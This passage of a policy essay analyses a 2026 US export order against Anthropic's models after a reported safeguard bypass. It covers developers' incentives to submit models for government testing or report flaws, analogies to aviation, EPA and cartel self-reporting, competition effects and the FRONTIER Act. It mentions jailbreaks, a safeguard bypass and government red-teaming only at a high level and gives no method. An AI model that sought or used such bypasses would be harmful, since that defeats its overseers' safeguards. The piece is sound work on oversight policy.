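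The danger of the models explains more of what officials did. It would lead us to expect them to restrict GPT-5.6 too, and they did. It also explains why they let trusted network defenders have Mythos 5 back before they let the public have Fable 5, since the defenders were less likely to misuse the models. But it doesn't explain why officials waited to act until three days after the release of a model they had already seen.

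The decision was less sudden than it looked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had by then threatened export controls, although a source close to Anthropic said it acted without any such threat. This may be why Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence and not the bypass. Amazon's report may have prompted an order that officials were already considering.

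The government carried out the order hastily. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, including any who could have helped fix the problem, and Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restrictions two weeks later. A more carefully prepared order would probably have exempted them from the start. Axios' sources described the order as a blunt instrument used in haste.

There is also good evidence of hostility toward Anthropic. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," an official told Axios. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if perfect safeguards proved impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", which is not a standard a developer can test its model against.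 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei's hands-off role in the talks reduced friction.

On the other hand, the White House had been improving relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Some distrust of a developer can also be legitimate, because officials who can't check every safeguard have to rely partly on the developer to fix problems and report them honestly.

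The danger of models of this class therefore best explains why officials restricted them, and haste explains why the order was so broad. The administration's hostility toward Anthropic probably helps explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request, but the evidence for this is weaker because OpenAI complied. A clearer test would be a company on good terms with the administration that refused a similar request, but there is no public example of this.

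### How the settlement increased the government's access

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the controls ended, the company made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own staff will work with the testers.
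- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

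Anthropic describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. They probably helped to end the controls, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited the company's promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The government therefore kept some leverage over the company while gaining more information about it.

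Officials will now test Anthropic's safeguards earlier and hear about jailbreaks that the company discovers itself. If another developer hasn't promised the same, officials may hear only about the jailbreaks of its models that outsiders report. This detection bias could make Anthropic look like the riskier company the next time officials consider an order. OpenAI may be in a similar position to Anthropic after working with CAISI for weeks on GPT-5.6.

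Anthropic has called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first measure.

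Such a scale would help officials decide more consistently when to act. But the companies drafting it would have their own models judged by it, so the government would need to check the scoring. The government would also have to look for jailbreaks in every comparable model, or the scale would apply mainly to developers whose jailbreaks it already knew about.

### The order against the three tests

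The government's record on treating equally dangerous models alike is mixed. It restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but by different means, and it did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic says that model could produce the reported results. These decisions could be consistent if the threshold was Mythos-level ability combined with imperfect safeguards, but outsiders can't confirm that because officials did not publish a threshold. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the episode, according to CyberScoop.

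The order does worse on the requirement that dangers should be about as likely to be found at one developer as at another. Fable 5 underwent thousands of hours of testing before its release, and Amazon and other companies tested it afterwards. The public doesn't know whether anyone searched comparable models as hard for the same weakness. Officials may therefore have acted on a weakness that other models shared, and they have shown no results that would rule this out.

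The order most clearly fell short of fair enforcement by giving Anthropic too little chance to see the case against it and respond. OpenAI had about a month of discussions before the government restricted GPT-5.6. Anthropic had one afternoon, although it already knew about Amazon's findings and its executives could argue with officials by phone. They argued about the bypass, but Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of foreign military use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in those conversations.

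## Why a developer may open its models to the state or hold back

The US government tested Fable 5 before its release, but three days after the release it barred Anthropic from offering the model to foreigners. Other developers could conclude that cooperation offers little protection, or that it is worthwhile in the end, because Anthropic's promises of more access probably helped it bring the model back. Their conclusion matters a great deal because developers of closed models can refuse most of the access that American officials now rely on.

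### The choice in numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let the government test its next model. Cooperation brings a benefit *b*, but there is a chance *p* that the testers find something that costs the developer *c*, such as a delayed launch. If the developer holds back, there is a smaller chance *q* that the flaw comes out anyway, at a cost *k*. That cost is higher because the developer looks as if it had something to hide. The developer does better by cooperating when

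b − pc > −qk.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) give two reasons why a developer might accept two or three weeks of voluntary testing. It could help prevent mandatory testing (part of *b*). It also avoids the headlines (part of *k*) that would follow if a company skipped federal tests and a wave of cyberattacks came next. They imagine a powerful hacking model released days before an election, when people would blame it for anything that went wrong. They also warn that developers will think cooperating invites leaks unless the government handles what it learns as carefully as it handles reports from private security researchers.

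With invented figures of b = 5, p = 0.3, c = 40, q = 0.1 and k = 60, the developer holds back, but only just:

| Situation | Cooperate | Hold back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 − 0.3 × 40 = −7 | −0.1 × 60 = −6 | Hold back |
| *c* halved for flaws found through cooperation | 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1 | −6 | Cooperate |
| Safer model, with *p* and *q* a third as high | 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 1 | −2 | Cooperate |
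| Outsiders can test the model easily (q = 0.3) | −7 | −0.3 × 60 = −18 | Cooperate |

Halving *c* is more than enough here, because a discount of about 8%, to just below about 36.7, would do. Raising *q* from 10% to 12% would also work, so a government can win cooperation either by treating cooperative developers better or by catching more of the uncooperative ones.

The chance *p* depends on the testers' access as well as the model. Testers who get the version without safeguards, and six weeks instead of one, will find more, so a developer that grants deep access takes a bigger risk with the same model. *c* depends on how the developer expects officials to react. A company on bad terms with the administration may expect a harsher response to the same flaw and therefore show less, which would leave officials knowing the least about the companies they most distrust.

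### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a more optimistic theory, in which the government needs no discount because a company's silence reveals that it has something unfavourable to hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In Milgrom's model, from *Good news and bad news*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

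Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, which they can prove but can't fake. If none publishes its score, customers assume each has the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 then gain by publishing. Customers now expect a silent developer to score 40, the average of the remaining two, so the one with 50 publishes too. Only the developer with 30 is still silent, so everyone can infer its score.

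This works only if developers can show their results, customers know the results exist, and everyone agrees on what a good result is. The American arrangements meet none of these conditions.

A developer whose model does well on the NSA's benchmark may be unable to publish the score, and may never learn it, so customers can't reasonably think less of a developer that reports no score.

Testing by invitation breaks the second condition. Suppose half of the silent developers have never been tested and would average 60 if they were, while the other half are hiding scores that average 30. A customer who can't tell them apart will expect 45 from any silent developer, so a developer that scored 40 is better off saying nothing. The customer will also underrate the untested developers, on average.

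As for the third condition, the salesman in Milgrom's example faces only buyers, while a developer also faces officials who can stop a sale. A high hacking score may be good news to a customer who wants a capable model and bad news to an official deciding whether to restrict it.

The theory often fails even in ordinary markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on health care, education and finance and concluded that full voluntary disclosure often doesn't happen, which creates a need for third parties to measure and publish quality. So officials shouldn't infer much from a developer's absence from a voluntary programme, especially one whose entry rules are secret.

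### Lower penalties for those who report

The second theory concerns people who know they have done something harmful. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked whether a government can go easier on those who confess without encouraging the offence. They showed that it can, if it sets the penalty for a reporter equal to the penalty that a silent offender should expect, or slightly below it. In the symbols used above,

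r = qk,

where *r* is the reporter's penalty. With q = 0.1 and k = 60, *r* is 6. A company tempted to skimp on its safeguards expects to lose 6 whether it later confesses or keeps quiet, so the temptation is no greater than before. The government saves money because it needn't investigate those who come forward, and the company swaps a gamble for a known cost.

Getting developers to report flaws they already know about takes a much larger discount than the one in the table. A developer that agrees to testing doesn't know whether the testers will find anything, but one that reports a known flaw is certain to be penalized. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the flaw. Reporting it brings 5 − 40 = −35, or −15 if the government halves the penalty, while silence brings −6 on average. The developer would report only if the penalty *c* were below 11. A government could therefore offer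 enough leniency to get developers to submit their models for testing, but not enough to get them to report the worst flaws they already know about.

Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small in the same way. They also noted that some offenders underestimate the risk of getting caught, some don't know they have broken a rule, and some have good reason to think nobody will find out.

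Under the formula, the right penalty for an AI developer that reports its own flaw rises with the chance that officials would have found it. If officials know one company's models well and have a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, the company's penalty for reporting it should be 18. If they have a 5% chance with another company, its penalty should be 3. The company that kept its distance from the government therefore faces one-sixth of the penalty for the same flaw. A government can avoid this unfairness only by making the chances of detection more equal.

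The theory also treats the developer's losses as a punishment that the government can reduce at will, but some of them result from measures that protect the public. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, officials should restrict it regardless of how they found out. They can still waive fines, keep the company's name out of the press and give it time to fix the problem.

### Pilots, polluters and cartels

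American aviation has offered such a bargain for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier but reported the incident only within their company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported it within ten days, it was not deliberate, it involved no crime or accident, and it was the pilot's first violation in five years. The system has collected more than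 two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The number of reports shows that people will use such a system, but not how much safer it has made flying, because airlines, aircraft and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. Nobody can use it to calculate how often mistakes happen either, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report them. Trust can also disappear quickly. Several American airlines lost their in-house reporting programmes for a time in the 2000s when managers and pilots' unions disagreed about whether reports could lead to discipline.

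The bargain would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a description of the model would usually identify the company. The body that receives reports could still be separate from the one that punishes, as in aviation. CAISI comes close because it cannot penalise developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

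Pollution enforcement provides more systematic evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drops the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel matched these self-reports to records of inspections and enforcement. As the arithmetic above suggests, leniency and the fear of detection both mattered. Plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported.

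In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared plants that had reported their own violations with similar plants that had not. The plants that reported later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. This is encouraging, although those plants may have already decided to clean up before they reported.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the same programme were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and were often faults in paperwork. This is partly because the programme excludes violations that cause serious harm. It is also what one would expect if the discount makes up for small embarrassments but not large liabilities.

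Cartel cases show that a large enough reduction in punishment can persuade companies to reveal serious secrets. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically given immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation starts. Nathan Miller studied twenty years of federal cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) and found that discoveries jumped after the change and then fell below their old level, which suggests that the policy first exposed cartels and then deterred new ones. But cartel members fear that a partner will confess first, whereas a developer that finds a flaw in its own model usually has no such partner.

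### The cryptography disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic faced this choice in 2026 over important security findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

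According to VandeHei, the companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power. The news "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked them to pause the work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google had halted its research in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it says the companies have restricted access to the findings. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

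The disclosures probably prompted the request. VandeHei tells the events in that order, and officials had no obvious other way to learn what unreleased models had found. They had some public warning from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, which described attacks by Mythos Preview on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. But neither attack affected any system in use, so the private reports must have been more alarming. Outsiders can't check the sequence closely, because the companies aren't publishing the exact dates of their discoveries.

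There is a good innocent explanation, though. When officials learn that widely used encryption is weaker than people thought, they have reason to limit further work until its users can replace it, whoever made the discovery. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. Google's treatment also fits this explanation. Google had told the government less than the other two and still had to stop, whereas we would expect officials to have treated it more leniently if they had been penalising candour.

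The NSA's interests are mixed. Its job includes breaking codes, and according to Geo News it is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI. But on 2 December, sooner than the companies expected, it warned the public about weaknesses found with AI and urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. It would hardly have done so if it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the notice also credited AI companies with disclosing the discoveries responsibly.

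That credit and the companies' influence over what became public are both part of *b*. The drawbacks are also considerable. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The NSA is also considering requiring security clearances, which could bar some foreign cryptographers from their own work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research themselves. Sam Altman, however, said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions about encryption. He may believe this, but OpenAI also has reasons to avoid a quarrel with the NSA.

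A developer deciding whether to report the next discovery will care more about how much a pause would hurt it than about the motive for the pause. A pause discourages reporting if it applies only to companies that report, but not if it applies to every developer with a comparable model. Suppose the pause causes a loss of 15 and the other figures stay as before. In the first case, reporting brings 5 − 15 = −10 and silence brings −6, so the developer keeps quiet. In the second, reporting still brings −10, but silence brings −15 − 6 = −21, so the developer does better by reporting.

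Reuters could not establish how widely the NSA planned to apply its proposed restrictions, whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Published accounts name only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having paused. Another American developer with a similar model could be continuing the same research because officials don't know about it or haven't asked it to stop.

A rule that covered only known discoveries would also give developers a reason not to look for any. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. A developer that skips those tests has nothing to report or pause, but after the release its customers may find the weaknesses that the tests would have revealed.

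## Effects on competition between developers

Developers that work closely with the US government gain some commercial advantages, but they also run risks that their rivals avoid. Anthropic, for example, was the only company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, then lost that business and had its newest models shut down for more than two weeks. There is good evidence that government contracts shift revenue from one developer to another, but much less evidence that government testing helps a developer sell its products.

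### What close contact is worth

Developers get expert testing largely at public expense. On a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI would have spent about $17.5 million from its first agreements in August 2024 to May 2026, by which time it had completed just over 40 evaluations. Even if all that money had gone to evaluations, they would have cost less than $440,000 each on average. That is trivial for a leading developer but could be a large expense for a start-up.

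The testers' skill probably matters more than the money. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, which few private firms could match. A developer without government testers can hire private ones such as Irregular, but those firms may lack the secret information about real threats that government experts have. Nobody appears to have measured whether fixing the flaws that testers find wins customers.

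Some companies also learn the rules early. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that, before the June order, the White House's cyber office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later commented on the draft framework. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that outsiders can't see which firms are shaping it.

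Research on medical devices suggests that knowing a regulator's criteria early can be valuable. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent about seven months (34%) longer in American regulatory review than later ones. Reviews became faster once the regulator published objective guidelines, while technological novelty made little difference. Small firms were also less likely to be first. A developer that has read the AI framework may similarly plan its launch better than one that hasn't, although no company has publicly blamed a lost sale on not having seen it.

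A reputation as "government-approved" could also attract customers. The best evidence is indirect. A financial-technology company halved its contract with Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, which suggests that the government's view of a developer can influence private customers. But the Pentagon's disapproval was highly publicized and carried legal risks, whereas a successful review may never become public.

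Winning one government contract can help a company win others. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its top-secret facility clearance, and a rival without one would need similar vetting before it could compete for the same work. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell et al., 2021) compared small firms that narrowly won Air Force research awards with firms that narrowly lost. When firms could propose their own ideas, the winners were more likely to get later defence contracts and venture capital. In traditional competitions, where the Air Force specified what it wanted, winning mainly led to more awards of the same kind.

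Anthropic's removal shows that this advantage can disappear quickly. Anthropic had the most experience of any supplier on classified networks, but it lost most of its position in under four months. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who chooses the first customers

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations got early access to their most powerful hacking models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported that the government would now have to approve both companies' partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would gain this control through Gold Eagle, the administration's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Quartz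 (2026), citing the same report, adds that companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into any model launch.

A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This denial doesn't quite address the report, because approving a partner is different from approving a release.

Other evidence shows that officials clear partners. They approved the first users of GPT-5.6 and the first users of Mythos 5 after its suspension, and the withheld framework records include 28 messages to AI labs about cleared partners. The public doesn't know how often officials refuse a partner, or what would happen if a developer ignored a refusal.

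This control affects competition among customers first. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month before its rivals can find and fix its weaknesses sooner. The control may also affect competition among developers, because a customer that has spent that month building its defences around one model has a reason to stay with it. Officials chose these customers from the labs' own customer lists, which favours developers that already have many large customers.

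But the control also burdens Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to share confidential customer lists with officials and may have to turn away organisations that want to pay. There is no public evidence that the administration has used partner approvals to favour one developer over another.

### What close contact costs

Delayed releases are the most visible harm to developers. After the White House asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the change "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could hold back their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service,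 welcomed the government's involvement as long as it balanced safety with broad access.

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of how much money is at stake. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day.

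Customers could still use Anthropic's older models while Fable 5 was unavailable, so the company lost only the extra sales that Fable 5 would have brought. If those sales were 10% of revenue, 18 days without the model cost about $230 million. The 10% is a guess, and Anthropic has not published a figure.

The fall in valuations that Kedrosky predicted had not reached Anthropic by the end of June. Mowshowitz explains that most of the company's reported loss for the first half, about $80 billion, was an accounting effect of its rising share value, which made the notes it had sold to investors worth more. Investors therefore valued the company far more highly after six months that included the Pentagon dispute and the June order, though they might have valued it even more highly without those events.

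Government testing also takes up staff time. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the export controls, and OpenAI kept experts there while officials examined GPT-5.6. Sending ten engineers to Washington would occupy a fifth of the technical staff at a company with fifty engineers, but it would barely affect a large developer.

The rules of the 30-day review may delay developers even further. Nolan takes the reported limits on employees' access to mean that a developer's own staff could lose some use of their newest model while officials examine it. Anthropic says in its IPO prospectus, the document it filed before first selling shares to the public, that its models write a large and growing share of its code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A month without its best model could therefore slow a developer's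 work on the next one, while a rival outside the review keeps working without that delay.

Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, though there is no public example of a rival obtaining them through US government testing.

The greater chance of restriction is better documented, because the pause in cryptography research reportedly set Anthropic back nearly two months. A developer that had made similar progress without telling anyone could have used that time to catch up.

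### What the designation cost Anthropic

The supply-chain risk designation provides the most detailed figures on lost business, but they come from Anthropic, which was asking a court to lift the restrictions. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters story, lists what the company's executives told the court in March 2026:

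| Business affected | Amount | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" of dollars | Forecast, if the government's actions stood |
| Sales to defence contractors and other firms dependent on the Pentagon | 50–100% of that revenue | Forecast |
| Recurring revenue from current and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Forecast of an immediate loss |
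| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales | The partner had switched to a rival's model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted, but not necessarily lost |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial-technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |

The last four rows describe events that had already happened. The business at stake in them totals about $300 million, less than 1% of the $33.1 billion Anthropic took in over the first nine months of 2026. The true total was probably higher, because the executives gave examples rather than a full list. More than 100 business customers had also contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

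These doubts went well beyond what the designation required. On 5 March, Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Four days later, the company told a court about its frightened customers. Both statements can be true, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer later admitted that this ban had no legal effect, but some customers had already reacted to it.

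The forecasts depended on the restrictions lasting, but many of the restrictions did not. A judge blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on 26 March. According to Mondaq, the government reported by 6 April that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and had told contractors to reinstate them. The other designation remained in force and kept Claude out of new Pentagon work, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models.

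Anthropic's overall revenue shows no sign of a multibillion-dollar loss. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so revenue grew about two and a half times in the quarter after the designation. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's. The designation may still have done harm, because a company growing this fast could lose billions in possible sales and still grow.

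In October the company still described the damage as a possibility. It warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies write such warnings cautiously to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what has happened.

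Anthropic's rivals gained some business, including OpenAI's classified deal and the Food and Drug Administration work. These sales moved because of a dispute over contract terms, not because any company's models had suddenly become better or worse.

### Does leaving out open-weight models help or hurt their makers?

In August 2026, smaller and open-source labs complained that the new framework could push customers towards large developers' closed models. Nolan reported that even companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit an open-weight model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan's article doesn't name the labs that complained or give an example of a lost customer, so it shows that labs were worried, but not that customers have moved.

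Others told Nolan that leaving out open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Which effect is larger depends on how long a model stays competitive and how many customers insist on a model that has been reviewed.

Suppose a model sells steadily until a better one replaces it on a fixed date, *N* days after its planned launch. A 30-day review would cost it 30/*N* of its sales. Staying out of the review would cost it *s*, the share of sales to customers who buy only reviewed models. Exclusion therefore hurts the developer when

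s > 30 / N.

Exclusion hurts a developer when more than about 8% of its sales depend on a review if the model stays competitive for a year, or more than 25% if it stays competitive for only four months. Exclusion is therefore more likely to help a developer when models go out of date quickly. But if a company can fit the review into its ordinary launch preparations, the review adds little burden, and exclusion is almost entirely a disadvantage.

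Many customers seem to care more about price. Axios reported in late June that the use of open-source Chinese models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, as customers tried to cut costs. However, officials had not yet finished the framework, and OpenRouter's users may be less cautious than a bank or a hospital.

Websites' response to European privacy law is a better guide to how cautious customers behave. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17%. Google and Facebook both gained market share, though the law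 did not require sites to favor them. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

The labs' fear is therefore reasonable. If a data leak or hacking scandal made customers nervous about untested models, they might well turn to the best-known suppliers, at least for a while. Open-weight developers would be in a stronger position if they could volunteer for review.

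### What certification costs small suppliers

Cloud-computing companies have dealt with a similar problem for over a decade. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Once one agency has authorised a service, others can reuse most of the work, which makes later sales easier. But the first authorisation can be very hard to get. Under the traditional process, a supplier needed an agency to sponsor it, and agencies often preferred suppliers whose services were already authorised.

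In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that suppliers' and agencies' estimates of the cost of certification ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. If certification cost $1 million, a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of that revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.003%, based on its annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

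The Pentagon's estimates suggest that such costs are only slightly lower for small companies than for large ones. For its cybersecurity certification of contractors, it estimated that a mid-level outside assessment would cost about $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one, excluding the cost of the security measures themselves. A contractor with 20 employees would therefore pay over $5,000 per employee for the assessment, compared with about $24 for one with 5,000.

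Waiting for a certificate can cost a start-up more than the certificate itself. A start-up that spends $1 million a month and waits a year for its first federal sale needs $12 million from investors to stay in business. A large developer can fund the wait from its other sales.

The government can shorten these delays. In 2025 FedRAMP said it had cut its own review from more than a year to about five weeks, and it opened a route that didn't require a sponsoring agency. At $1 million a month, a five-week wait would cost the start-up a little over $1 million. Suppliers still need time to prepare, so the total saving is smaller than the change in review times suggests.

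The AI review is less burdensome in some ways, because it is voluntary, lasts at most 30 days and doesn't require a developer to buy a certificate. The burden could grow if customers or agencies began to demand proof of a review, because developers would then need one to compete. The start-up would also have to find out how to apply, which is still difficult while the rules are secret.

### Is access spreading?

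The strongest reply to these worries is that the government now works with more AI companies than before. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that the Pentagon dispute led to new deals with other frontier companies. Only Anthropic's model was on the classified networks at the start of 2026, but by May the Pentagon had classified agreements with eight suppliers. The Pentagon said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". How quickly it replaced Anthropic suggests that newcomers can win work from an established supplier.

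But seven of the eight are very large companies. The exception is Reflection, a new developer of open-weight models, so being new or releasing open weights does not rule a company out. However, Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025, so it is a poor guide to how a small firm would fare.

A list of suppliers also doesn't show who gets the work. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. Suppose one supplier does 65% of the Pentagon's AI work and the other seven do 5% each:

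1 / (0.65² + 7 × 0.05²) ≈ 2.3.

The Pentagon would then have eight suppliers on paper but little more competition than between two equal ones. The real shares aren't public.

The Pentagon's list therefore supports the claim that access has spread among large developers. It is much weaker evidence that access has spread among smaller ones, and it has little bearing on the pre-release review, whose participants the government still hasn't named.

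## Institutions that could give every developer the same examination

More contracts and briefings won't give every developer the same examination, because they reach only the companies that officials invite and that agree to take part. Other arrangements could do better, though each would correct only part of the problem. Some would provide equal access, which means examiners study every developer's models to exactly the same depth. Others would set an equal minimum, which means examiners test every comparable model to a set depth and go further where they have a reason to.

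### The FRONTIER Act

A legal duty would stop developers from choosing whether anybody examines them. The most detailed bill before Congress is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

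| Tier | Threshold over the past three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | The computing threshold only | A public report with each new model; notice of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A public risk framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; risk summaries on internal use, normally every three months |
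| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The tiers don't depend on whether a company has a defence contract or keeps its weights private. The bill would therefore cover American developers of open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone the public report but would still have to send it to the Commerce Department, so a civilian office might learn at least the basics about models that only the Pentagon uses.

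The thresholds have two weaknesses. A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier, so a lab that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. The Commerce Department could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, although developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is half the threshold.

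The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors and verifiers could have access to any records, systems and staff they reasonably need, which is far more than CAISI is known to see. The developer could restrict copying or require auditors to read documents on its premises. A verifier would have to disclose any significant limit on what it saw.

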